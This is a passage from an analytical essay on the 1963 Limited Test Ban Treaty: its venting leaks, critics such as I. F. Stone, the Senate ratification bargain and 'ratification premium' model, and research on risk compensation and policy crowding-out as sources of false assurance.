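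The Soviet Union faced less pressure from its own public and made no comparable effort. After a serious leak in September 1971, an American official told a British diplomat that there had been six in the past year, and that both superpowers benefited from a "gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". They may never have made an explicit bargain, but American protests after the mid-1960s were mostly private, and press coverage dried up. One purpose of this silence was to keep people from turning against testing in general. The test ban had led people to believe that the superpowers had stopped putting fallout into the air, and both governments withheld information that would have corrected that belief. Defence officials knew about the leaks, however, so the leaks are evidence about public assurance, not about whether the military relaxed.

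### Stone's "theater of delusion"

The journalist I. F. Stone made the most forceful case against the treaty from the disarmers' side in The New York Review of Books in May 1970. He had called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion", and he described the test ban as the outstanding example. His argument runs as follows:

1. The treaty looked like a first limit on the arms race, and Kennedy presented it as a chance to slow that race down.
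2. The administration was already planning a large expansion, from just over 500 missiles to more than 1,700 by 1966, and saw no reason to change the plan.
3. To win over the generals and the Senate, it promised intensive underground testing and described the treaty as a way of staying ahead.
4. Laboratories used that testing to perfect multiple warheads and missile defences.
5. Public support for disarmament, which had grown out of fear of fallout, faded once the fallout stopped.
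6. The best opportunity for serious arms talks since the war was therefore lost, and SALT began nearly seven years later than it could have.

Stone has good evidence for the second and third steps, most of it from testimony by McNamara and the Joint Chiefs, but his test counts are less reliable. The Atomic Energy Commission told him by telephone that the United States had carried out 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since, so he concluded that there had been more than twice as many tests in seven years as in the previous eighteen. He correctly suspected that these figures left out many secret tests. The later official list shows 331 tests before the treaty and about 296 from then until the end of 1969. Stone was therefore right that the yearly rate was much higher than the earlier average, but wrong that there had been more tests since the treaty than before it.

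His sixth step is the hardest to assess. Stone shows that Khrushchev wanted more than a test ban in July 1963. Khrushchev asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, and suggested freezing or cutting military budgets, reducing troops in Germany, and posting inspectors at airfields and railway junctions to guard against surprise attack. The Western negotiators agreed only to consult their allies about the pact. On this reading, the treaty was narrow because Kennedy wanted it to be.

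However, an offer to talk does not guarantee an agreement, and Stone's own missile figures weaken his argument. He estimated that the United States had more than six times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union in 1963. A freeze would have locked in that advantage, which Soviet generals probably would not have accepted for long. Cameron's account of an unwritten bargain over Germany and Berlin also suggests that Moscow gained more in the summer of 1963 than the "atmospherics" Stone describes.

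### Was a comprehensive ban available in 1963?

A comprehensive test ban was probably out of reach by the time the negotiators met in Moscow. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections two weeks earlier, and the Senate was not going to accept a comprehensive ban without them. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that the United States needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to keep its lead, so they disliked even a limited ban and were much more opposed to a comprehensive one. This supports Miller's account of why Kennedy settled for the limited treaty, which can't have displaced a comprehensive one that had already failed.

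The case for a missed chance is stronger for the previous winter, when the two sides were a few inspections apart. Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that both leaders were deeply committed to a comprehensive ban. DeWitt uses Seaborg's account to argue that the weapons laboratories did much to block the ban, partly by devising ever more elaborate ways the Soviet Union might cheat.

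Kennedy's officials also had reason to think that some cheating would be tolerable. Canfil (2020), in *Trump's Nuclear Test Would Risk Everything to Gain Nothing*, describes a report commissioned by the administration's arms control agency and the Pentagon's head of research. The agency conceded that tests below about 20 kilotons might go undetected, and many defence officials expected secret tests to improve Soviet battlefield weapons. But the report concluded that a test ban would serve American interests even if the Soviet Union was certain to cheat, because it would slow Soviet progress on the large strategic weapons that mattered more. Kennedy agreed. If some cheating was tolerable, the disagreement over seven inspections or three was mostly about what each leader could persuade his own generals to accept. That was still a real obstacle, and critics who say Kennedy should have pushed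 harder have to explain how he would have won 67 votes in the Senate.

The substitution charge fits the years after 1963 better. The National Academies conclude that the treaty reduced the pressure for a comprehensive ban at home and abroad by ending atmospheric tests, and that as a result there was little serious effort to negotiate one for 14 years. But it's less clear that a comprehensive ban was achievable during those years, since the Pentagon and the laboratories continued to oppose it.

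The public pressure for a comprehensive ban came from fear of fallout, so anything that ended atmospheric testing would have weakened it, including an informal halt without a treaty. To keep the public as alarmed as it was in 1962, the superpowers would have had to go on contaminating the air, and nobody could be sure that years of this would produce one. Critics who regret the lost pressure should take that contamination into account.

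### Would there have been fewer tests without the treaty?

Without the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union would most likely have kept testing as they had in 1961 and 1962, when they tested more than 200 weapons. The Soviet Union alone carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days in 1961. It had almost no experience of testing underground and, without a treaty, little reason to accept the extra expense. There would probably have been at least as many tests in total, with many of them in the atmosphere.

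Neither superpower tested nuclear weapons in 1959 or 1960, although no treaty bound them and each had only announced publicly that it would hold off if the other did. There was less testing under these pledges than at any point in the 1960s under the binding treaty. Eisenhower formally ended the American pledge at the end of 1959 but continued to refrain from testing. The moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union announced a huge series of tests that it had prepared in secret, one day before the first explosion. Another moratorium in 1963 might have stopped underground tests for a while, but after that surprise few people in Washington would have relied on one.

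### What the treaty did about fallout

The treaty achieved its most immediate aim, reducing fallout, and Bechhoefer judged that it did so almost as completely as a comprehensive ban would have. Between 1953 and 1958, the three nuclear powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests. The fallout contained strontium-90, which is radioactive and passes through milk into children's bones. According to Burr and Montford, a government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

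The superpowers then stopped adding to the fallout, apart from leaks. Bomb tests had pushed radioactive carbon in the air to nearly twice its natural level in the northern hemisphere by 1963–64, and it has declined since as the oceans and plants absorbed it. Fallout already in the air kept coming down for years, so the full benefit took time. Still, this was a large gain for public health, and it came from the part of the treaty that critics tend to dismiss as cosmetic.

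France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 210 French and 45 Chinese tests in all environments, far fewer than the two superpowers conducted. The Nixon administration secretly collected data on the effects of the French explosions. State Department officials warned that this could amount to participating in a banned test, which the treaty forbids, but Henry Kissinger overruled them.

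Kennedy had also hoped that the treaty would make it harder for other countries to get nuclear weapons. It banned atmospheric tests by the many states that joined, but in April 1964 an American intelligence committee found that neither geology nor cost would stop a new nuclear state from testing underground. The treaty could discourage such a state politically, but it was not much of a technical barrier.

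### The long road to the 1996 treaty

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the parties repeated the preamble's promise to seek an end to all tests. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers undertook to negotiate an end to the arms race. At review conferences in 1975 and 1980, key non-nuclear states criticized Washington and Moscow for failing to make progress on a test ban, but although they could cite the preamble's promise, it gave them no way to enforce it.

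In 1974 Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They needed an agreement for a summit, and the limit was high enough to avoid a fight over inspections. Some supporters of a comprehensive ban complained that the limit was too high to be meaningful and would be hard to remove once it was in a treaty. The 1963 treaty had faced the same substitution charge, but the 1974 treaty had no comparable benefit for public health.

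President Carter reopened negotiations on a comprehensive ban in 1977, and they made unexpected progress. The United States had decided that compulsory inspections were overrated, since a government that had cheated would never let inspectors reach the site. Under the new draft, one country could request a visit and the other could refuse if it explained why. The superpowers also agreed to ten unmanned seismic stations on each other's territory. These terms largely settled the dispute over inspections that had blocked a comprehensive ban in 1963.

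The talks failed anyway, and President Reagan then dropped the effort. DeWitt stresses a summer 1978 meeting where the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories argued against the ban. One of them, Harold Agnew, later said they had persuaded Carter not to introduce it. The National Academies give more weight to the administration's reluctance to endanger SALT II with a second controversial treaty, and then to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On either account, solving the verification problem was not enough, which makes it less likely that a couple more inspections would have delivered a comprehensive ban in 1963.

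The United States began a new moratorium in October 1992, after the Cold War had ended, and President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in every environment, on September 24, 1996. In the 33 years since the limited treaty, the United States had carried out 723 more tests and the Soviet Union 494. The 1963 treaty may have caused some of that delay, but opposition from the Pentagon, the laboratories and several presidents would explain much of it even without the treaty.

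The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force as of 2026 because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, have not done so. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The 1963 treaty therefore remains the broadest ban on nuclear tests with full legal force, and it allows underground tests.

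## What small treaties cost in political capital

The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed 66 votes from the 99 senators who took part, and it got 80. While seeking ratification, Kennedy made promises to the military and to Senate leaders. Critics of small treaties regard such promises as a waste of political capital. Because political capital is a metaphor, testing their complaint requires finding something countable.

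### Votes, time and concessions

Votes are the form of political capital least like money, because a senator who votes for one treaty can still vote for the next. His support is lost only if the first vote gets him into trouble at home or in his party and makes him less willing to vote for another treaty.

Time is scarcer. Miller estimates that a new administration loses about a year reviewing its predecessor's policies, and that election years are often bad too, so as many as two years in every four may be poor for arms control. In 1976 President Ford put a nearly finished SALT II agreement on hold and stopped using the word "détente" because Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination.

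Concessions can be measured like the depth of a treaty, by comparing what a president gives with what he would have done anyway. A president who promises the generals a bomber he already wanted has given up very little.

A small treaty reduces the political capital available for a large one only if the two compete for something limited, such as Senate time or the patience of the same senators, or if a concession made for the first hinders the second. President Carter's reluctance in 1978 to put a comprehensive test ban before the Senate alongside SALT II is a fairly clear case of competition. It is an imperfect example for critics of small treaties because, although SALT II was shallow, few people in Washington considered it minor.

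### Paying the price before the Senate votes

In Miller's account, arms control had achieved little by 1984, even though verification and bargaining with Moscow had both turned out to be easier than early theorists feared. He puts much of the blame on domestic politics. Before the United States can propose anything, the White House, the State Department, the arms control agency and several parts of the Pentagon have to agree on it, and each protects its own interests. Carter said that SALT II took as much negotiation at home as with the Soviet Union.

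The Joint Chiefs of Staff have usually supported finished treaties in the Senate, which can make them look easy to persuade. Miller's explanation is that they already got what they wanted before the treaty was finished. If so, a president concedes more than the promises made during ratification. The concessions also include limits that negotiators did not seriously pursue, such as a ban on multiple warheads in SALT I.

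Miller sees some value in these obstacles because they also protect the country from poor agreements. He also thinks a president's influence can vary. Kennedy in 1963, and Nixon and Kissinger during SALT I, took control of the policy themselves and got results.

### The bargain of 1963

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told Defense Secretary McNamara that the test ban then under discussion "would not, at this time, be in the national interest". They mainly objected that the Soviet Union could secretly conduct tests too small to detect while the United States obeyed the ban. They opposed any treaty that did not let the United States legally conduct tests that small, and they repeated this objection in June. A treaty that allowed underground testing met the objection, although the Chiefs also wanted to keep testing everywhere else.

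On July 9, Kennedy met Vice President Johnson, McNamara and General Taylor, the Chiefs' chairman, in the Oval Office. They discussed the Chiefs' opposition and the coming debate in Congress, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum (2007), which released a recording. The negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty later that month. Taylor then sent the secretary of state a list of questions (*Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, 1963). He asked why Moscow now wanted a treaty it had repeatedly rejected, and whether the treaty offered the United States any military advantage or had to be "justified on other grounds". The Chiefs did not yet support the treaty, and Taylor wrote that the answers would have "an important bearing" on the position they took in the Senate.

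The hearings opened on August 12. Time's *Defense* quotes the Chiefs' joint statement that the treaty's military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable". General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said he would probably have opposed it if the negotiators had not already initialled it. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* reports that all the Chiefs stressed that their support depended on continued underground testing. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles but was not one of the Chiefs, opposed the treaty outright. So did the physicist Edward Teller, who thought it would prevent the United States from perfecting a missile defence.

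Taylor's warning about "a euphoria in the West" belongs to these hearings. It helps to explain the safeguards, which are mostly promises that the United States would not relax. The Senate debate of September 11, which survives in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a copy of pages from the Congressional Record, includes a summary by Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He said the executive branch had promised to do four things:

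1. carry out "intensive underground testing programs";
2. maintain "the vitality of our weapons laboratories";
3. stay in "a high state of readiness to test in the atmosphere" in case of violations;
4. improve the systems for detecting and identifying other countries' nuclear activities.

Fulbright also told the Senate that the laboratories had gained staff during the 1958–61 moratorium, and that the United States had tested underground within about two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. If he was right, the second safeguard protected against a decline in the laboratories that had not happened during the moratorium. But a quick underground test is weak evidence of readiness to test in the atmosphere, which the third safeguard was meant to maintain.

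As the Senate debate opened on September 9, Kennedy agreed with Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, and Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, to send a letter, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. He sent them identical letters, at their suggestion. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, called approval of the treaty "not only safe but necessary". Dirksen read the letter to the Senate on September 11. Fulbright said it reaffirmed what officials had told his committee and made clear that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. Senator Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, said he would support the treaty, citing the president's assurances that underground tests would continue and that there had been no hidden concessions to Moscow.

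The Senate approved it on September 24.

### What the treaty cost Kennedy

Kennedy won with 14 votes to spare. A press report from July 30, before the hearings began, Papers Past's *Test Ban Treaty*, predicted that a hard core of about 20 senators would vote against. Eight weeks later 19 did, so the promises do not seem to have converted many committed opponents. It seems more likely that they kept the Chiefs on Kennedy's side and stopped the opposition from growing to the 34 votes it needed than that he promised more than he had to. Kennedy thought he needed the Chiefs, and he could not have known the margin in advance.

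The 1963 test ban treaty took up much of the Senate's attention, but only briefly. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) covers eleven days of hearings in 1,028 printed pages, and an Armed Services subcommittee held its own hearings. But the Senate voted only 47 days after Kennedy submitted the treaty. On September 11, Senator Jacob Javits complained in the same session about the slow pace of civil rights legislation. The civil rights bill was still in a House committee, so the treaty probably was not delaying it.

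The effect of the concessions is harder to judge. Better detection would have made a comprehensive ban easier to verify, so the fourth safeguard helped the larger treaty. The first safeguard worked against it by promising more of the testing that a comprehensive ban would end. The administration wanted underground testing anyway, so it gave up little by making the promise in 1963. But the promise turned a policy into a public pledge to generals and senators, which a later president would have to break to stop testing. This is the best evidence in the 1963 record for the claim that the treaty used up political capital. It rests on what Kennedy promised, though, and would hold even if he was more popular after the debate than before it.

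### Why doves pay more

Late in the second week of hearings, Senator Thomas Kuchel of California asked the chemist Willard Libby how a senator was supposed to decide when the scientists and the generals were both divided. Libby told him he would have to make up his own mind.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) analyses senators in Kuchel's position. Kreps and colleagues think that a dove could have made peace with communist China, contrary to the common claim that only a hawk like Nixon could have done it. But they think a dove would have had to give up more to win approval at home, and they call this extra concession the ratification premium. Their evidence is a mathematical model and case studies of four agreements. They ran no survey experiment, so their work gives reasons to expect a premium but no general estimate of its size.

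In the model, politicians care about two things, the resources left for use at home and the influence that military strength brings abroad. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *n*, a politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *n*)

where *g* measures how much he cares about influence abroad. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one. Suppose both countries spend 20 percent of their resources on their militaries, and a treaty would have both cut to 10 percent. With *g* set at 1.25 for a hawk and 0.45 for a dove, the formula gives these results:

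| Outcome | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.425 | 1.025 |
| Treaty, and the rival complies | 1.525 | 1.125 |
| Treaty, and the rival cheats | 1.317 | 1.050 |

Hawkish and dovish leaders both gain from a treaty that the rival keeps. If the rival cheats, a hawk is worse off than with no treaty, so he will sign only if he trusts the rival. A dove still comes out ahead, because he wanted to spend less anyway. Senators can therefore learn something about whether the treaty is safe from a hawk's signature, but not from a dove's.

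A dovish president can get around this by winning the endorsement of a senator who understands defence and is known to be tough. That senator can ask for something in return, usually more military effort in an area the treaty does not cover. Other senators can still learn from the endorsement if they can see what concession the president made, because an endorser who knew that the rival was going to cheat would demand a larger one.

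A dove who does not want to give the tough senator anything in return for an endorsement can instead propose cuts so modest that the senator will endorse them anyway. Critics say a president uses up his political capital on a small treaty, but in the model he may settle for a small treaty because he is unwilling to give up what a larger one would require.

### The price of SALT I and SALT II

The Pentagon demanded modernization in return for supporting SALT I, so Nixon agreed in 1972 to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber and to increase the defence budget in other ways. He conceded very little beyond what he would have done without the treaty. Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway", and Nixon had asked for extra Trident money before he concluded the agreements. The limits on offensive missiles passed by 88 to 2 in the Senate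 and 329 to 7 in the House.

Nixon did accept one condition from Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat whom hawks in both parties followed. He backed Jackson's amendment calling for any future treaty to give the two sides equal limits, which left the next negotiators with less room to bargain.

Carter was in a weaker position in 1979. He had cancelled the B-1, and many senators thought him soft on defence. After the 1978 elections Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that the White House needed to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators. Jackson compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, came out against the treaty in June.

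Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military questions, joined two other senators in asking for real increases in defence spending of 4 to 5 percent a year. Carter had requested 3 percent. After five years, growth of 5 percent would produce a budget about 10 percent larger than growth of 3 percent. Carter resisted in July, conceded part of the increase in October, and announced about 4 percent on December 12. Five days later, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him that America's military position was still declining. Carter also risked losing votes on the other side, since three senators had already urged him not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up weapons the treaty did not cover.

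The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and Carter gave up on a vote. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty in mid-to-late August. If so, the delay hurt Carter more than the extra percentage point did. He had announced a larger military budget without getting the treaty, although he might well have raised spending after Afghanistan anyway.

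The comparison fits the model, but other things had changed between 1972 and 1979. Nixon signed SALT I as relations with Moscow were improving, while Carter faced a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba and the hostage crisis in Iran as well as Afghanistan. A hawkish president with a weaker case might also have struggled in the autumn of 1979. Nunn was also not quite the hawkish endorser that Kreps and colleagues' model describes, because their index of political positions places him as slightly more dovish than the senator whose vote would have been decisive.

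### Is a small treaty cheaper?

Their second pair of cases is more troubling for defenders of small treaties. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 Moscow Treaty. Barack Obama's 2010 New START treaty had fairly similar terms and by some counts made smaller cuts. Obama promised $80 billion for modernizing the nuclear arsenal when he sent it to the Senate, later raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years, and still won by only 71 to 26. Not all of this money was a concession, since Obama accepted that some modernization was necessary, but he said the sum went beyond what he preferred.

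In the model, the political capital a president needs to get a treaty ratified rises with the depth of the cuts and with the other party's benefit from denying the president a victory. That benefit exists however little the treaty does, so part of the requirement is fixed. If the fixed part is large, presidents get little in return for the capital they use on small treaties. If it is small and the total depends mostly on depth, a symbolic treaty should require almost no political capital. The Senate voted 88 to 0 to approve the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which a Democratic president had signed and which required very little of anyone. The fixed part was probably much smaller then than it was by 2010, when the parties had moved further apart. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents in particular to respond by looking for agreements that do not need ratification.

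### Success may also create capital

Defenders of small treaties reply that a success can make the next agreement easier. Kennedy (1963) expressed the hope that the test ban "may lead to further measures" when he submitted it in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Under the model, this could happen if Moscow keeps a first agreement. Senators would then have more reason to trust it with a second, and a president should need to offer them less.

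The 1963 test ban may not have helped later treaties through the Senate. The Senate went on to approve the Outer Space Treaty, then the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 83 to 15, then SALT I, but the Outer Space Treaty required little and a hawk negotiated SALT I. A later run of successes clearly did not carry over. Between 1988 and 1996 the Senate approved six major arms control treaties with Moscow, each with at least 87 votes, but in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only 7 percent of Republicans in favour.

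Miller believed that the early successes of the 1960s had helped make arms control respectable, but that years of slow and modest results had since done much to discredit it. Treaties the public barely notices probably can't create much goodwill either. Just before the New START vote, a Pew survey found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. The 1963 treaty had a better chance, because people were frightened of fallout and could see what the treaty was for.

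The best way to tell the two effects apart would be to follow the same senators from one treaty to the next. Jackson's support was crucial for the test ban, he accepted SALT I in return for an amendment, and he rejected SALT II. His support became harder to win, as critics would expect, but SALT II also covered more than SALT I, and Soviet forces had grown in the meantime. A fair comparison would need two treaties of similar depth, with similar presidents and similar relations with Moscow, and few such pairs exist.

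Internal records could help show whether a small treaty uses up political capital or creates it, which votes cannot do. If it uses up capital, some officials should have shelved a stronger proposal because the first fight had exhausted the Senate's patience. If it creates capital, some officials should have revived a proposal they had been holding back and cited the earlier vote as their reason. The 1978 decision to protect SALT II by delaying the comprehensive test ban comes close to the first kind of evidence. The 1963 record is less helpful to the critics, because the comprehensive ban had failed before Kennedy used any political capital on the limited one.

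## How an agreement can produce false assurance

When General Taylor warned senators in 1963 about euphoria in the West, he was predicting how people behave once they feel safer. Researchers have tested similar predictions on drivers, householders, activists and government officials. Very little of this work concerns treaties, but it gives some idea of when people relax and whether they end up worse off.

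### Three reasons to take less care

Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels better protected. A driver whose car has good brakes may follow the car in front more closely. The brakes do protect him, but he trades some of that protection for something else he wants, such as a quicker trip. He may still be safer than he was with bad brakes.

Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a warehouse worth $100,000 has a 3 percent chance of burning down each year, and sprinklers costing $1,500 a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. An uninsured owner would install them because they reduce his average loss by $2,000 a year. If an insurer covers 90 percent of any loss and charges the same premium with or without sprinklers, they reduce the owner's average loss by only $200, so he goes without them even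 though he judges the risk of fire correctly.

Arms control agreements rarely create moral hazard in this strict sense, since nobody compensates a country when its rival cheats. But a similar problem can arise inside a government, because a president gets the credit for a treaty when he signs it, while the public and his successors bear most of the loss if it fails years later.

Symbolic reassurance is a gesture that quiets a public without doing much about what the public feared. The American political scientist Murray Edelman developed the idea in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He wanted to explain why laws regulating business often changed so little, and why the people who had demanded them seldom complained. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

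1. A large, unorganized public feels threatened by something it cannot easily observe, such as the pricing practices of monopolies.
2. The government passes a law that condemns the threat and perhaps creates an agency to deal with it.
3. The public takes the law as a sign that someone has the problem under control, and stops pressing.
4. Small, organized groups follow the details closely and continue to get the tangible benefits they want.

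Edelman thought that the most publicized laws often did the least to change who got what. The test ban fits his account in some ways, since ordinary people could not observe underground tests, while the weapons laboratories knew exactly which tests they could still do. But the treaty did reduce fallout, so the public may have been quieter afterward partly because people had gotten what they wanted.

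In Edelman's account, the public has false assurance because it thinks it is safer than it is. By contrast, a driver with better brakes can be right about how much safer he is, and an owner of an insured warehouse can be right about his risk of fire.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows why this difference matters. Its numbers are made up and do not estimate any real danger.

Harm = *h*(1 − *r*)(1 − *ke*)

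Here *h* is the size of the hazard, *r* is the share of it that the agreement removes, *e* is the effort people keep up (from 0 to 1), and *k* is how well that effort works. Effort could mean military spending, intelligence work or protest. If *h* is 10, *k* is 0.5 and people make a full effort, harm without an agreement is 5.

| Share the agreement removes | Harm if effort stays the same | Harm if effort falls by 20% |
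|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The same relaxation makes people less safe after the weak agreement but leaves them safer after the stronger one. A drop from full effort cancels the agreement's benefit when it reaches *r*(1 − *k*) / [*k*(1 − *r*)], which is about 5 percent for the weak agreement and 43 percent for the stronger one. A symbolic agreement usually has an *r* close to zero, so even slight relaxation can outweigh its benefit.

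The result also depends on how well the effort was working. If *k* is 0.9, a 5 percent loss of effort cancels even the agreement that removes 30 percent of the hazard. If *k* is 0.1, people can cut their effort by 47 percent before they lose the benefit of the weak agreement. A critic who says a treaty lulled the public therefore has to show that the public's vigilance had been effective.

Harm also depends on what people believe about the agreement. Suppose people always relax until they think they face the same danger as before, an extreme form of risk compensation. If an agreement removes 20 percent of the hazard and they know it, they cut their effort by 25 percent and harm stays at 5. If they believe it removes 20 percent but it removes only 5 percent, they make the same cut in effort and harm rises to 5.9.

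People who correctly judge how much an agreement protects them can keep up their previous effort and get its full benefit. They relax only if they value what they save more than the safety they give up. But people who overestimate their protection give up safety they would have kept had they known the truth. In the model, the overestimate can only add to harm. If the agreement removes none of the hazard, any relaxation makes people less safe.

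The argument assumes that the people who relax are the ones in danger and that effort always reduces harm. Research on road safety raises doubts about the first assumption, and rivalry between states about the second.

### What seat belts did to driving

In the 1960s the US government began requiring safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared trends in road deaths with economic and other variables to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. His most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

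Peltzman argued that drivers have a "demand for risk", so they drive faster or less carefully when a crash becomes less likely to kill them. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarizes the result as fewer deaths among people in cars, offset by more deaths among people outside them. If Peltzman was right, drivers were still safer overall, and the added danger fell on pedestrians. Arms control may have a similar problem, because officials who relax after a treaty may not be the people who suffer if it fails.

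Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did, but they disagreed about its size:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the benefit of the safety devices appeared to swamp it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data. He found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no evidence of offsetting.
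- Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found that offsetting was large enough to weaken the effect of regulation, though their estimates were imprecise.

Garbacz reversed Peltzman's conclusion by putting better data into much the same model, which is worrying. All these researchers had to estimate how many deaths there would have been without the rules, and small changes to that estimate can change the conclusion. Historians of arms control face the same difficulty and have only a handful of treaties to study.

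Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests found some offsetting but relied on totals for whole countries or states. In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, they looked at individual drivers instead. Careful drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, yet these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and his colleagues inferred that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips.

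Racing drivers are an unusually clear case, because they know their cars well and have a strong reason to go faster. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that a crash would kill them. Few voters know as much about a treaty as a racing driver knows about his car, so they can respond only to what they hear about it and may not respond to real protection at all.

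### Nudges and the carbon tax

Experiments on whether a weak measure reduces support for a stronger one are closer to the substitution charge than road safety research, which is about how much care people take. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on a carbon tax and a much milder policy, a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 201 Americans imagined they were policymakers. Half could adopt a tax of $40 per ton of carbon or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

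Nothing prevented people in the second group from choosing both policies, but fewer of them chose the tax. The researchers then repeated the test in several forms:

| Test | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with new participants | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost to consumers | 46% | 38% |
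| Another experiment stressing the cost | 45% | 26% |
| Same, with a retirement-savings nudge instead | 44% | 44% |
| Choosing on one policy before seeing the other, general public | 61% | 43% |
| Same, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. The retirement nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so people were probably not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

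A fall of 15 to 20 points in support for the tax may or may not change what a government does. In the first experiment, a majority still supported the tax after the nudge became available. When the general public decided on the nudge first, support fell from a clear majority to a minority.

False assurance explains part of this. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the final experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect, support for the tax was 72 percent, and the nudge remained about as popular. This supports the Hudson Institute lecturer's view that the main danger is mistaking a weak measure for a strong one.

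However, even participants who knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it once they could choose the nudge, so a mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation. An easier alternative may give people an excuse to avoid a burden they never wanted. Substitution can therefore happen without false assurance, and honest labels may not prevent all of it.

### Feeling that one has done enough

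Seth Werfel, a political scientist, tested whether people support less government action when they feel they have already done their part. His article, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), draws on surveys of more than 14,000 people in Japan, where a national campaign had encouraged households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. In the main survey of about 12,000 people, Werfel gave half a checklist and asked them to tick the energy-saving actions they had taken. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that people who received the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They were also more likely to think that individual action mattered more than government action.

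Both groups had lived through the same campaign, so Werfel was testing the effect of reminding people what they had done. He later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. This fits the idea that they felt they had made enough progress, but it is weaker evidence, because people who save a lot of energy may differ in other ways from those who save little. Werfel's test of whether feeling morally good made people oppose government action was inconclusive.

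One of Werfel's smaller tests is especially relevant to symbolic agreements. A checklist with a single easy action, such as recycling one item in the past week, made no statistically significant difference to support for the tax, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. But people who ticked a box saying they thought recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax. If this result is reliable, stating a good intention can reduce support for action even when the person has done nothing. This is only one result, and Werfel warned against applying his findings to people who spend their lives campaigning for the environment.

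*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) describes a similar experiment in New Zealand with 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks (small rural properties). Some of them first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that the reading reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture, and was more likely to affect views on climate policy than on policy to protect wildlife.

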